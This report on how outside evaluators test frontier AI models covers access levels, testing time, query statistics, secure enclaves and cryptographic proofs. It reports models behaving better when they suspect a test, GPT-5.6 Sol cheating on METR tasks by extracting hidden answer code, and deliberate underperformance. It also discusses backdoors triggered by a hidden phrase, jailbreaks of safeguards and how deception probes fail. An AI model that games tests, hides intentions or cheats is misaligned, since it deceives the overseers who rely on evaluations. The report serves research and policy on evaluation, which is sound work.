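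This dispute seems to have affected CAISI directly. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because of concern about Burns' past work at Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI still had no permanent head and that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more money and attention. CAISI's new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

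A tester that companies can drop at any time has reason not to annoy them. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which is an odd description for an independent evaluator. Hatheway also objects that government testing concentrates on national security and neglects matters such as privacy. She proposes instead a network of research institutes with stable funding that would publish their methods and results.

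CAISI's biggest loss has been in what it can publish. In May the Commerce Department removed a page about CAISI's newest agreements without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that CAISI would probably continue testing models for use inside government.

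The government has published some information. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared in July, and in October CAISI, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency issued guidance on handling AI agents that escape control, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes. But the guidance doesn't cover how particular models performed, and the evaluations that Budd and Khanna cite are all of Chinese models. Congress and the public have therefore learned about flaws in foreign products that anyone can download and test, while the government has mostly not published its findings on unreleased American models, and outsiders have no other way to get those findings.

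### Common methods across governments

Governments that test the same model in different ways may reach different conclusions about it. An international network of government institutes has worked on this problem since November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members met in Seoul in 2026, around the time they finished their first joint guidance.

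*Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is mainly for evaluators outside government. It recommends that they define what they want to measure before choosing a test, and check whether the test measures it. It advises against benchmarks so easy that all the leading models score near the top, and benchmarks whose questions a model may have seen in training. If software marks the answers, the guidance recommends that people check a representative sample of its marks.

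Its most useful advice is that, to compare models fairly, evaluators should always mark answers by the same rules but need not always ask the questions the same way. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and refuses the other 25, its score is 60%, but it was right on 80% of the questions it attempted. Evaluators should report the 60% if they want to know how the product behaves. If they want to know what the model is capable of, they should reword the questions to reduce refusals, record each change and run the test again.

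The guidance covers only tests that software can mark. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, tests of how a model tends to behave, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. It also does not explain how to interpret results, so two governments could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether a model is safe to release.

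Individual members have begun to fill some of these gaps. Singapore's institute has written about testing a whole product instead of the model alone. France's institute advises evaluators with little time or money to start by identifying the decision a test will inform and the results that would change it. The network will pay particular attention to agents in its next joint work.

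## How much access an evaluator needs

Two evaluators who follow the same method can reach different conclusions if they have different levels of access to the model, background information about it, or time. A tester with three days to examine a model's full internals may learn less than one who can only send it questions but has a month. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common way to describe these arrangements that covers all three factors.

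### Model access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but each category covers several things that a developer can grant or refuse separately. With black-box access, an evaluator only sends inputs and reads outputs. One developer might provide only the nearly finished model, while another might add earlier versions from different points in training, the raw chain of thought, a way to turn off the filters, and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

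Grey-box access can include some activations (the numbers that pass between a model's layers), as well as fine-tuning and log-probabilities (the output probabilities on a logarithmic scale). White-box access gives the evaluator all the activations, plus the gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output. The evaluator can also retrain the model towards a goal it chooses.

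The information covers four subjects: the training data, how the developer sets up the model for use, the developer's own tests, and the safeguards. A developer can disclose a little or a lot about each. For example, it might confirm only that its test results don't contradict the evaluator's, as OpenAI once did for METR. It could go further and describe its methods, sample sizes and margins of error, or hand over full reports and transcripts. Disclosure about training data can range from listing excluded topics to letting the evaluator search the data under controlled conditions.

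How much an evaluator can do with other kinds of access depends on how much time it has. Charnock and colleagues think that one to three weeks is usually enough to find obvious weaknesses with existing tests, but not to design new tests or rerun those that failed. If a company allows only a few days, giving the evaluator hundreds of pages of documents helps little, because there won't be time to use them.

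Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with earlier versions, a helpful-only version, chains of thought and control of the filters | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | AL2 plus full activations and gradients, retraining towards a chosen goal, and full access to the filters |
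| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training, standing instructions to the model, statements about internal tests, and how the safeguards work | AL1 plus tool settings and detailed test methods | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, and the thresholds at which filters act |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
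| When it might suit | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk | A significant jump in capability | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the result |
| Term in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

### What the EU Code means by "appropriate"

The last row of the table is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation of the EU Code of Practice. The Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company can meet this requirement through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means whatever the companies themselves accept as the best way to do this, so if they all give evaluators little access, that standard stays low.

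Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum under the Code, but warn that best practice won't always be enough. The Code arguably calls for more. Its first recital states that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. On that reading, AL2 would be the normal starting point for a model that might be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues believe companies could provide AL2 today, and they cite examples from 2023 of companies giving outsiders access to fine-tuning and log-probabilities.

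They place full activations and gradients in AL3, beyond the state of the art, because no outside evaluator was known to have tested a closed model with them. But the Code already lists both among what evaluation teams should receive "as appropriate". It extends this access to independent external evaluators, subject to background checks on people who may see the weights of unreleased models. A company that refuses a request for activations therefore has to argue that they are unnecessary for the test or that the security risk is too great.

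The Code also forbids companies from storing or analysing an evaluator's test questions and results without permission, which makes it harder to adjust a model to a particular test. A company may go without external evaluators if its model is as safe as an older one that has already passed assessment, or if it searched early and found no one qualified.

Evaluators' access in January 2026 was well below AL3, and often below AL1. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reported that evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data, chains of thought, model internals or even basic documentation about training. Chains of thought have since become easier to get. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the raw chain of thought, a "railfree" version of the model and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR used the model through a programming interface,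 so its access was still black-box, though generous.

Access also varies between companies within a single study. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. The testers could read the full chains of thought of the three Claude models but not of GPT-5, so they had less evidence about why GPT-5 behaved as it did.

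### How long evaluators get

The Code gives "at least 20 business days", or four weeks, as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. In that time evaluators have to design or adapt their tests, fix faults, run the tests and analyse the results. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, each had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, though elsewhere in the paper they give the figure as one week.

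*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026. Claude did the research and miclchen checked only some of the entries, so a few details may be wrong.

| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
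| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

METR came closest to the Code's figure with GPT-5. It received a first version of the model four weeks before release, although the evaluation took three weeks.

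Apollo Research had the first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before its release, but had less than twelve days to test it. It decided that it could not develop the experiments it needed and gave no formal assessment. This is the only refusal among the 16 entries in *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its work on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Refusing was probably better for readers than a hurried test, which they might have taken as evidence that the model was safe.

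There is little sign that access has improved since. According to a blog post by the software vendor MindStudio, Apollo had roughly three days with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but this figure needs confirmation. The same month, UK AISI received no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

Anthropic has signed the Code, but the three working days given for Opus 4.6 are less than a sixth of the 20 the Code suggests. This does not prove that Anthropic or any other company broke the Code, because the 20 days are an example, the Commission could not enforce the underlying duties until August 2026, and a company may have given another evaluator longer. Most companies publish no figure.

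Besides the delay and staff time, developers can reasonably object that a model may change so much over a four-week access period that evaluators end up testing something different from what the public gets. But short periods have the same problem if they come too early. UK AISI spent six hours attacking the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and found a "universal jailbreak", a way past them that worked generally. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. An extra day at the end might have let UK AISI test the fix, which a few more days at the start would not have done. Evaluators need an early version to build their tests on, and then the final version to repeat them on.

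### What a limited number of queries can miss

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 queries on average, independently of other queries. The chance of missing the behaviour in *n* queries is (1 − 0.0001)^*n*. With 3,000 queries, that chance is about 74%, so the evaluator will probably see nothing. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the evaluator needs about 30,000 queries. A product that handled 100 million queries a day would produce the behaviour about 10,000 times daily.

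An evaluator who sees no instance of a behaviour in 3,000 queries can still estimate an upper limit on how often it occurs. If it occurred more often than about once in 1,000 queries, the evaluator had at least a 95% chance of seeing it. As a rule of thumb, when no query shows the behaviour, the highest plausible rate is three divided by the number of queries. An honest report would give that limit instead of stating that the model does not behave this way.

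Sending 30,000 short questions takes little time, but a single run of an agent test can take hours. If each run lasts an hour and the evaluator can keep 50 going day and night, three days allow 3,600 runs and leave a 70% chance of missing our one-in-10,000 behaviour. A week allows 8,400 runs and leaves a 43% chance. Four weeks allow 33,600 and leave a chance of about 3%. Even these figures assume that the test worked perfectly from the first hour and that nobody needed time to read the results.

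Good information can greatly reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs. For example, if the developer's tests suggest that the behaviour appears mostly when the model has access to a payment system, the evaluator can concentrate on those cases. If the behaviour occurs there once in 100 runs, about 300 runs give the same 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Log-probabilities can reduce the number of queries even further. If a dangerous answer begins with "yes" and a safe one with "no", a single query will show the probability the model gives to "yes", even if it is as low as 0.0001. This works less well for an agent, whose dangerous behaviour may build up over hundreds of small steps.

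The formula also assumes that the test queries resemble the queries that set off the behaviour. This assumption can fail if the model has a backdoor, meaning that someone trained it to misbehave only when a query contains a particular phrase. An evaluator who never uses the phrase could send a million queries and find nothing. Charnock and colleagues give backdoors as an example of a flaw that is much easier to find with white-box access, even if a black-box evaluator has the full training data.

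### Experiments that varied the access

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this with an "auditing game", in which teams examined a language model that had a hidden objective. As Goyal and colleagues summarise it, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. Deeper access evidently helped, but the successful team had both weights and data, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered. The model was also certain to have a hidden objective, and an evaluator of a new frontier model can't assume there is anything to find.

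In experiments published in November 2026, Goyal and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, independently varied an auditor's access, data and computation. The auditor was a small neural network called a probe. Its access ranged from the model's output alone to the model's raw scores and then its hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. The researchers measured data by the number of queries or recorded replies, and computation by the size of the probe. They ran every combination 64 times.

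Their first task was a traditional fairness audit, in which the probe had to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers to use as training examples for the probe. With all but the smaller probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can estimate from enough outputs alone.

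In the second task, an auditor asks for the model's answer in one case, and a dishonest developer supplies its answer in a different case, chosen to look plausible. The probe had to spot the substitution, this time on 1,500 small classifiers. The researchers rated it on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When the probe saw only the final prediction, it got about 0.5, however many queries it had. Averaged over all amounts of data and computation, access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08 and the last hidden layer another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, nearest the input, added another 0.05, probably because it retains information about the original case that later layers have lost. More queries helped too, up to about 100 per model.

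The third task tested whether a probe could tell lies from honest replies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90, slightly worse than its 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it scored 0.98. Results varied widely between models. On Mistral's model, the probe scored 0.78 from the text alone and gained 0.21 from full access, while on Google's Gemma it scored 0.91 from the text alone and gained 0.08.

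All of these lies came from models instructed to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on other kinds of lie, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, a model lied by choosing a different answer when the question suggested a harmful purpose. The probes for two of the models did no better than guessing there, and they did slightly worse with access to the hidden layers than with log-probabilities alone. The probes had apparently learned to recognise a model that had been told to lie, so they would be of little use for detecting one that lies without being told to.

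### How far these results apply to frontier models

The classifiers in the first two tasks are small, with five input numbers and three hidden layers. The reasoning behind the fairness result holds for a model of any size, so these tasks are enough to establish that the right kind of access depends on the question. But they can't be used to estimate how many extra queries would make up for a missing layer in a model like GPT-6.

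The open-weight models are a more realistic test, and anyone can repeat the experiment on them. But researchers trained the probe on up to 3,000 replies already labelled as honest or false. An auditor of a new model would first have to collect such replies, and these could not include the most worrying lies, which nobody has recognised yet.

Goyal and colleagues' finding that more computation helps little concerns only the size of the probe, which had at most 30,000 parameters for each layer it read in the lie-detection task. They did not vary the work that frontier evaluators usually use computing power for, such as running thousands of agents for hours. The auditor also did not retrain the model, change its activations or look through its training data.

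The method also sets only a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve. A better technique might get more out of the deeper layers, so the results don't show that those layers contain nothing useful. The main charts plot the best of the 64 runs, so a single audit would usually do worse.

The most useful result for policy is that the access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being tested, so a rule on access should specify that claim first. For a fairness audit, a regulator could reasonably accept access to outputs alone and require that the evaluator be allowed many queries. But final predictions, however many, cannot show whether the company is substituting answers.

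### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness matters because a clean result is good evidence only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. An unsafe model might misbehave in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspects one, it has a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 trials without misbehaving, so a clean result would be very reassuring. If it recognises 90% of the trials as tests, that chance rises to about 60%, and a clean result would be very weak evidence of safety. More trials will help a little, unless the model recognises all of them.

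The problem affects clean results more than bad ones, because a model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it detected the test.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 behaved better when its chain of thought included reasoning about being tested. Researchers edited the chain of thought as the model worked. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment, because it requires editing the model's chain of thought.

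Reading the chain of thought does not catch every case in which a model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned its suspicion in only 0.8%. These figures depend on how well Anthropic can interpret activations, and there is no independent record of what the model suspected to check them against.

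Newer models have made the problem worse. In May 2026, Apollo Research found more evaluation awareness in Meta's Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before. Forkast reported that Apollo also found signs of it in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. Testers use different scenarios and definitions, so comparing percentages from separate reports is not a reliable way to rank models.

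Companies have started to qualify their own claims accordingly. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) asked the company to investigate evaluation awareness more deeply.

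### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research wrote its May 2026 proposal with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. It argues that black-box tests can no longer support firm claims about loss of control, because evaluators must now assume that a model suspects a test. At a minimum, it wants outside evaluators to have:

- the raw chain of thought
- the ability to fine-tune the model
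- a version with fewer safeguards
- the tools the model would use
- activations, by default wherever there is reason to suspect that a model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms

Some companies can also "steer" a model by changing its activations so that it treats a test as real. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found that certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. More generally, if a company used a form of access in its own tests, it should offer outsiders equivalent access unless it can show they don't need it.

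Apollo Research would benefit from this access because its business is testing models for deception. Parts of its proposal also go further than its evidence. Evaluation awareness may affect every test of whether a model is *willing* to cause harm, but it seems unlikely to matter much for the fairness audit that Goyal and colleagues describe.

The finding of diminishing returns is mostly compatible with Apollo Research's view. Goyal and colleagues found that the first hidden layer made a large difference to lie detection and that the other layers made little. This supports giving evaluators some access to the model's internals but casts doubt on whether they need full access. We can't conclude anything from it about fine-tuning or steering, where the evaluator changes the model and observes the effect.

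The poor results on unfamiliar lies are a bigger problem for Apollo Research's argument that training can hide a bad intention from a model's outputs more easily than from its activations. The argument may well be true, but evaluators still have to know what the intention looks like in the activations, and a probe that detects one kind of lie may miss another. Goyal and colleagues also cite a study in which white-box lie detectors beat black-box ones only slightly. Evaluators who receive activations should therefore have to show that their detector works on kinds of deception it was not trained on.

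Apollo Research's strongest demand is that outside evaluators get the same access as the company. The company already has the tool and has decided that its own assessment would be weaker without it, so an outsider who lacks it can't check the most important part of the company's argument. Equal access carries security risks, but companies can reduce them with controlled interfaces or supervised work on their premises. It would also give evaluators no view inside the model if the company chose not to look there itself. Evaluators therefore also need a fixed minimum of access, and Apollo's list is a sensible one for models that might deliberately deceive their testers.

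IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* also calls for standard access for outside evaluators, but adds that policymakers should strengthen post-release safeguards. This is a good precaution, because even the best access may not make pre-release tests trustworthy again.

METR ran into a different limit when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if it left those attempts out. METR considered none of these figures reliable, and based its conclusion that the model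 was not far ahead of its rivals partly on other test scores from OpenAI. More access to the model would not have solved this, because METR had already caught the cheating and needed tasks on which the model could not cheat.

METR found the openness of this misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since a company that notices cheating would probably notice worse misbehaviour. METR might be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. It concluded that evaluators cannot rule this out with a traditional test before release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

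## Testing models without exposing secrets

A developer has more to lose from a leak when an evaluator can see more of its model. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because the questions lose their value if a developer trains a model on them, on purpose or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study as finding strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of the 31 models it examined.

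With an open-weight model, an evaluator can download the weights and run the test on its own computers. To test a closed model, the evaluator usually has to send its questions to the developer's servers in plain text. The developer may promise not to record them. Writing on behalf of Google DeepMind, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that such promises, backed by contracts, have long kept outsiders' questions confidential. Evaluators can't check this claim, though it may be true.

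### Mutual privacy

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the privacy problem using four sets of information. P_M is what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide from the owner, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if P_M overlaps with R_E or P_E overlaps with R_M, and it is mutual if both pairs overlap.

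An evaluator may need activations or training data that the developer wants to keep secret. The evaluator may also want to keep its test questions secret from the developer. A model can answer questions without its developer reading them, but the developer wants to know that testers are keeping to the agreed rules and not, for example, trying to copy the model. The easiest way to find out is to watch what they type, which reveals the questions.

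The ARC-AGI benchmark's creators tested OpenAI's o3 model using only a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off the company's servers.

An evaluator may also want to hide its methods and scoring rules. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with Volkswagen's cars, whose software detected the official emissions test from details such as speed and steering wheel position, then changed how the engine's controls worked. An AI company could cheat more easily, because it usually knows when someone is testing its model and controls the model throughout.

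However, secrecy can also make evaluations less effective. After METR's predecessor audited an Anthropic model, the company said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of this benefit from deeper access and better information, without giving up their independence. The evaluators would still have to rediscover some things the company's engineers already knew.

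One solution is a neutral intermediary who sees both sides' secrets and passes on only what each side needs, but it is hard to find someone both sides trust.

### The Gemini tests

A secure enclave uses hardware to do the intermediary's job. It is an isolated part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. Anyone can check the signatures against certificates the manufacturer publishes.

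The chip can therefore sign a hash of the software it is running, a process called attestation. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software does. Before sending any secrets, each party checks that the signed hash matches the hash of the software it agreed to.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for this purpose, first tried the idea on AI evaluation in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. It involved no real secrets, since it used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions.

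On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced two tests in which both sides had real secrets to protect. AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in the local context. AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test, but AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed.

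Trask and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the test code.
2. One party starts an enclave on a cloud computer and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint and checks it.
4. Each party uploads its material through an encrypted connection. It may black out secret parts of its code if a tool confirms that those parts use only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out.
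5. Each party reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the parties have chosen, and shuts down.

In AVERI's test, the enclave ran on Google's own cloud service, using one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or answers in either test, and neither evaluator could see the weights.

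The participants published the method but no score for Gemini. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Keeping the results confidential is reasonable for a first trial, but it meant the public learned nothing about whether the model was safe.

### What an enclave can prove

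If the hardware and software work as intended, attestation proves that the approved code ran on the model Google supplied, but not that customers get the same model. A company could supply an unusually cautious version for the test and sell a different one.

To close this gap, the enclave could record a fingerprint of the weights it tested, and the company could run its product in enclaves that attest to the same fingerprint. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype that lets users check that the model they are using passed its audit. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants at a meeting on verification also thought current methods could prove which version of a model is running.

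An enclave also cannot verify the quality of the questions, so easy prompts would produce just as valid a signature as difficult ones. It doesn't prevent evaluation awareness either, because the model still processes the questions even if the company can't see them.

A developer that cannot see an evaluator's prompts cannot tell whether the evaluator is misusing the model. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* suggests running an open-source language model inside the enclave as a monitor. The evaluator could verify in advance what the monitor would look for, and the developer would not have to read everything.

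Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the Gemini tests fell short of the full design. Rebuilding Gemini from open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code and get exactly the same fingerprint. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

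Google's role in attestation seems the most serious weakness. An enclave protects its user unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude against that user. In AVERI's test, the cloud provider was Google, the company AVERI was hiding its questions from. Nothing suggests that Google cheated, and it would have had little to gain in a trial with a small model. But a government with classified questions should want a different cloud provider or a separate attestation service. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, so using a different provider is possible.

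Enclave security also depends on who controls the hardware. SecurityWeek reports that researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves by placing a device between the processor and its memory. An attacker with those keys can make an unprotected AI program appear to be running inside an Nvidia enclave. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud provider has. AVERI's test relied on Intel's enclave technology.

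Trask and colleagues, citing an Nvidia article, put the extra computation from using an enclave at less than 5%. Getting the parties to agree takes much longer than running the test. The 2024 trial took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, and moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds of that. In 2026, legal agreements and code review were still the main obstacles.

Large models will be harder to test privately. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one graphics processor, but a frontier model needs many, and the timing of messages between processors could reveal something about the model's design. CAISI is also researching private evaluation with OpenMined, under an agreement announced in NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

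### What cryptographic proofs cost

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. To use a zero-knowledge proof, a company publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint that ties it to one set of model weights. When the model answers a question, the company attaches a proof that those weights produced the answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Producing these proofs is slow but has become much faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed about 13 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that does this for 4,096 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Each proof costs about 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as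 long as running the model.

A tester needs 30,000 queries to be fairly sure of catching a behaviour that occurs in one in 10,000 queries. If each query came to 4,096 tokens, proving them all at Sable's speed would cost about $1,900 and take 32 days on one processor, or just over three days on ten. That is affordable for an important test, although frontier models are larger and would cost more.

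Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it works on a model with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active per token, and processes about 111 tokens a second on one H100. By default, though, each proof checks only the token that follows a 1,024-token passage.

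Sable and FlashProve also have to alter the model by replacing its ordinary arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. Ordinary AI arithmetic involves rounding that can vary with the hardware and the number of requests, so there is no single exact answer to prove. Sable's version of one model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 86.3% of positions. A proof about the altered model is therefore weak evidence about the product unless the company sells the altered version.

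Faster methods check less of a model's computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds on a seven-billion-parameter model, while the paper's method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the whole computation. The developer then reveals the values along one path through the network, so a single check can miss a change elsewhere in the network.

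None of these proofs hides the evaluator's questions, because the company still runs the model and has to read its input. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data while it stays encrypted, could hide them, as could secure multi-party computation, which divides the work so that no party sees all the data. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) finds that both add significant overhead. For now, enclaves are the more practical way to protect a test's questions. Proofs are better suited to showing afterwards that a company is still running the model it committed to.

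### Simpler safeguards

Most evaluations use more ordinary precautions, which mainly protect the developer.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A room on the developer's premises | Weights and documents, which stay on the company's machines | The company may see the questions, and visitors can remember what they read |
| A restricted interface | Weights, because the evaluator can request only certain outputs | The company can record the questions, and some outputs reveal details of the model's design |
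| Logged, time-limited accounts | The model, by limiting how long a stolen password works and helping to trace a leak | A thief can do damage before anyone notices |
| Confidentiality levels inside the evaluator | The developer's secrets, by limiting how many people know them | Someone may put information at the wrong level |

Evaluators can combine these measures. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine models partway through training, which would mean reading large numbers of raw chains of thought. MINT Research reports that Apollo would run these examinations on machines the developer controls, with a limit on how fast data can leave, much as in the AI 2040 plan.

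### Evaluators as targets

METR has had to protect several companies' secrets at once. As of February 2026, its policy has six confidentiality levels. Only researchers evaluating an unreleased model can query it or read its answers. Everyone at METR refers to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and to its developer as the "playful-panda lab".

Some of METR's rules cover leaks that are easy to overlook. Staff should keep sensitive names out of calendar entries, which appear on the screens outside meeting rooms. They should not bet on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside information on. Even confirming that METR does not have a particular model can help an outsider work out which ones it has. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations.

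These rules did not prevent two security incidents in 2026, which METR (2026) described in August. In March, a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server that held a METR key to public models. An AI-written app on the server had a flaw that silently turned off the login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its tests often use huge numbers of tokens. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill and no spending limit.

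The second incident, in May, was more worrying. Someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. They probed its public systems, tried stolen passwords and sent staff fraudulent messages, using AI agents to search for weaknesses. METR had also accidentally left a flaw in its public transcript viewer that could expose unpublished results. The database behind the viewer was meant to contain nothing sensitive, but some material from restricted models had ended up there. METR took the viewer down after the warning and put it back a few days later without spotting the flaw. An independent researcher eventually found it and told METR.

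METR believes that neither attack reached sensitive data. The first attacker was probably looking for any exposed key, so only the second incident is good evidence that hackers single out evaluators. The separation between levels worked in March, when the researcher involved had no access to sensitive material. It partly failed in May, because one filing mistake put restricted material behind a public website.

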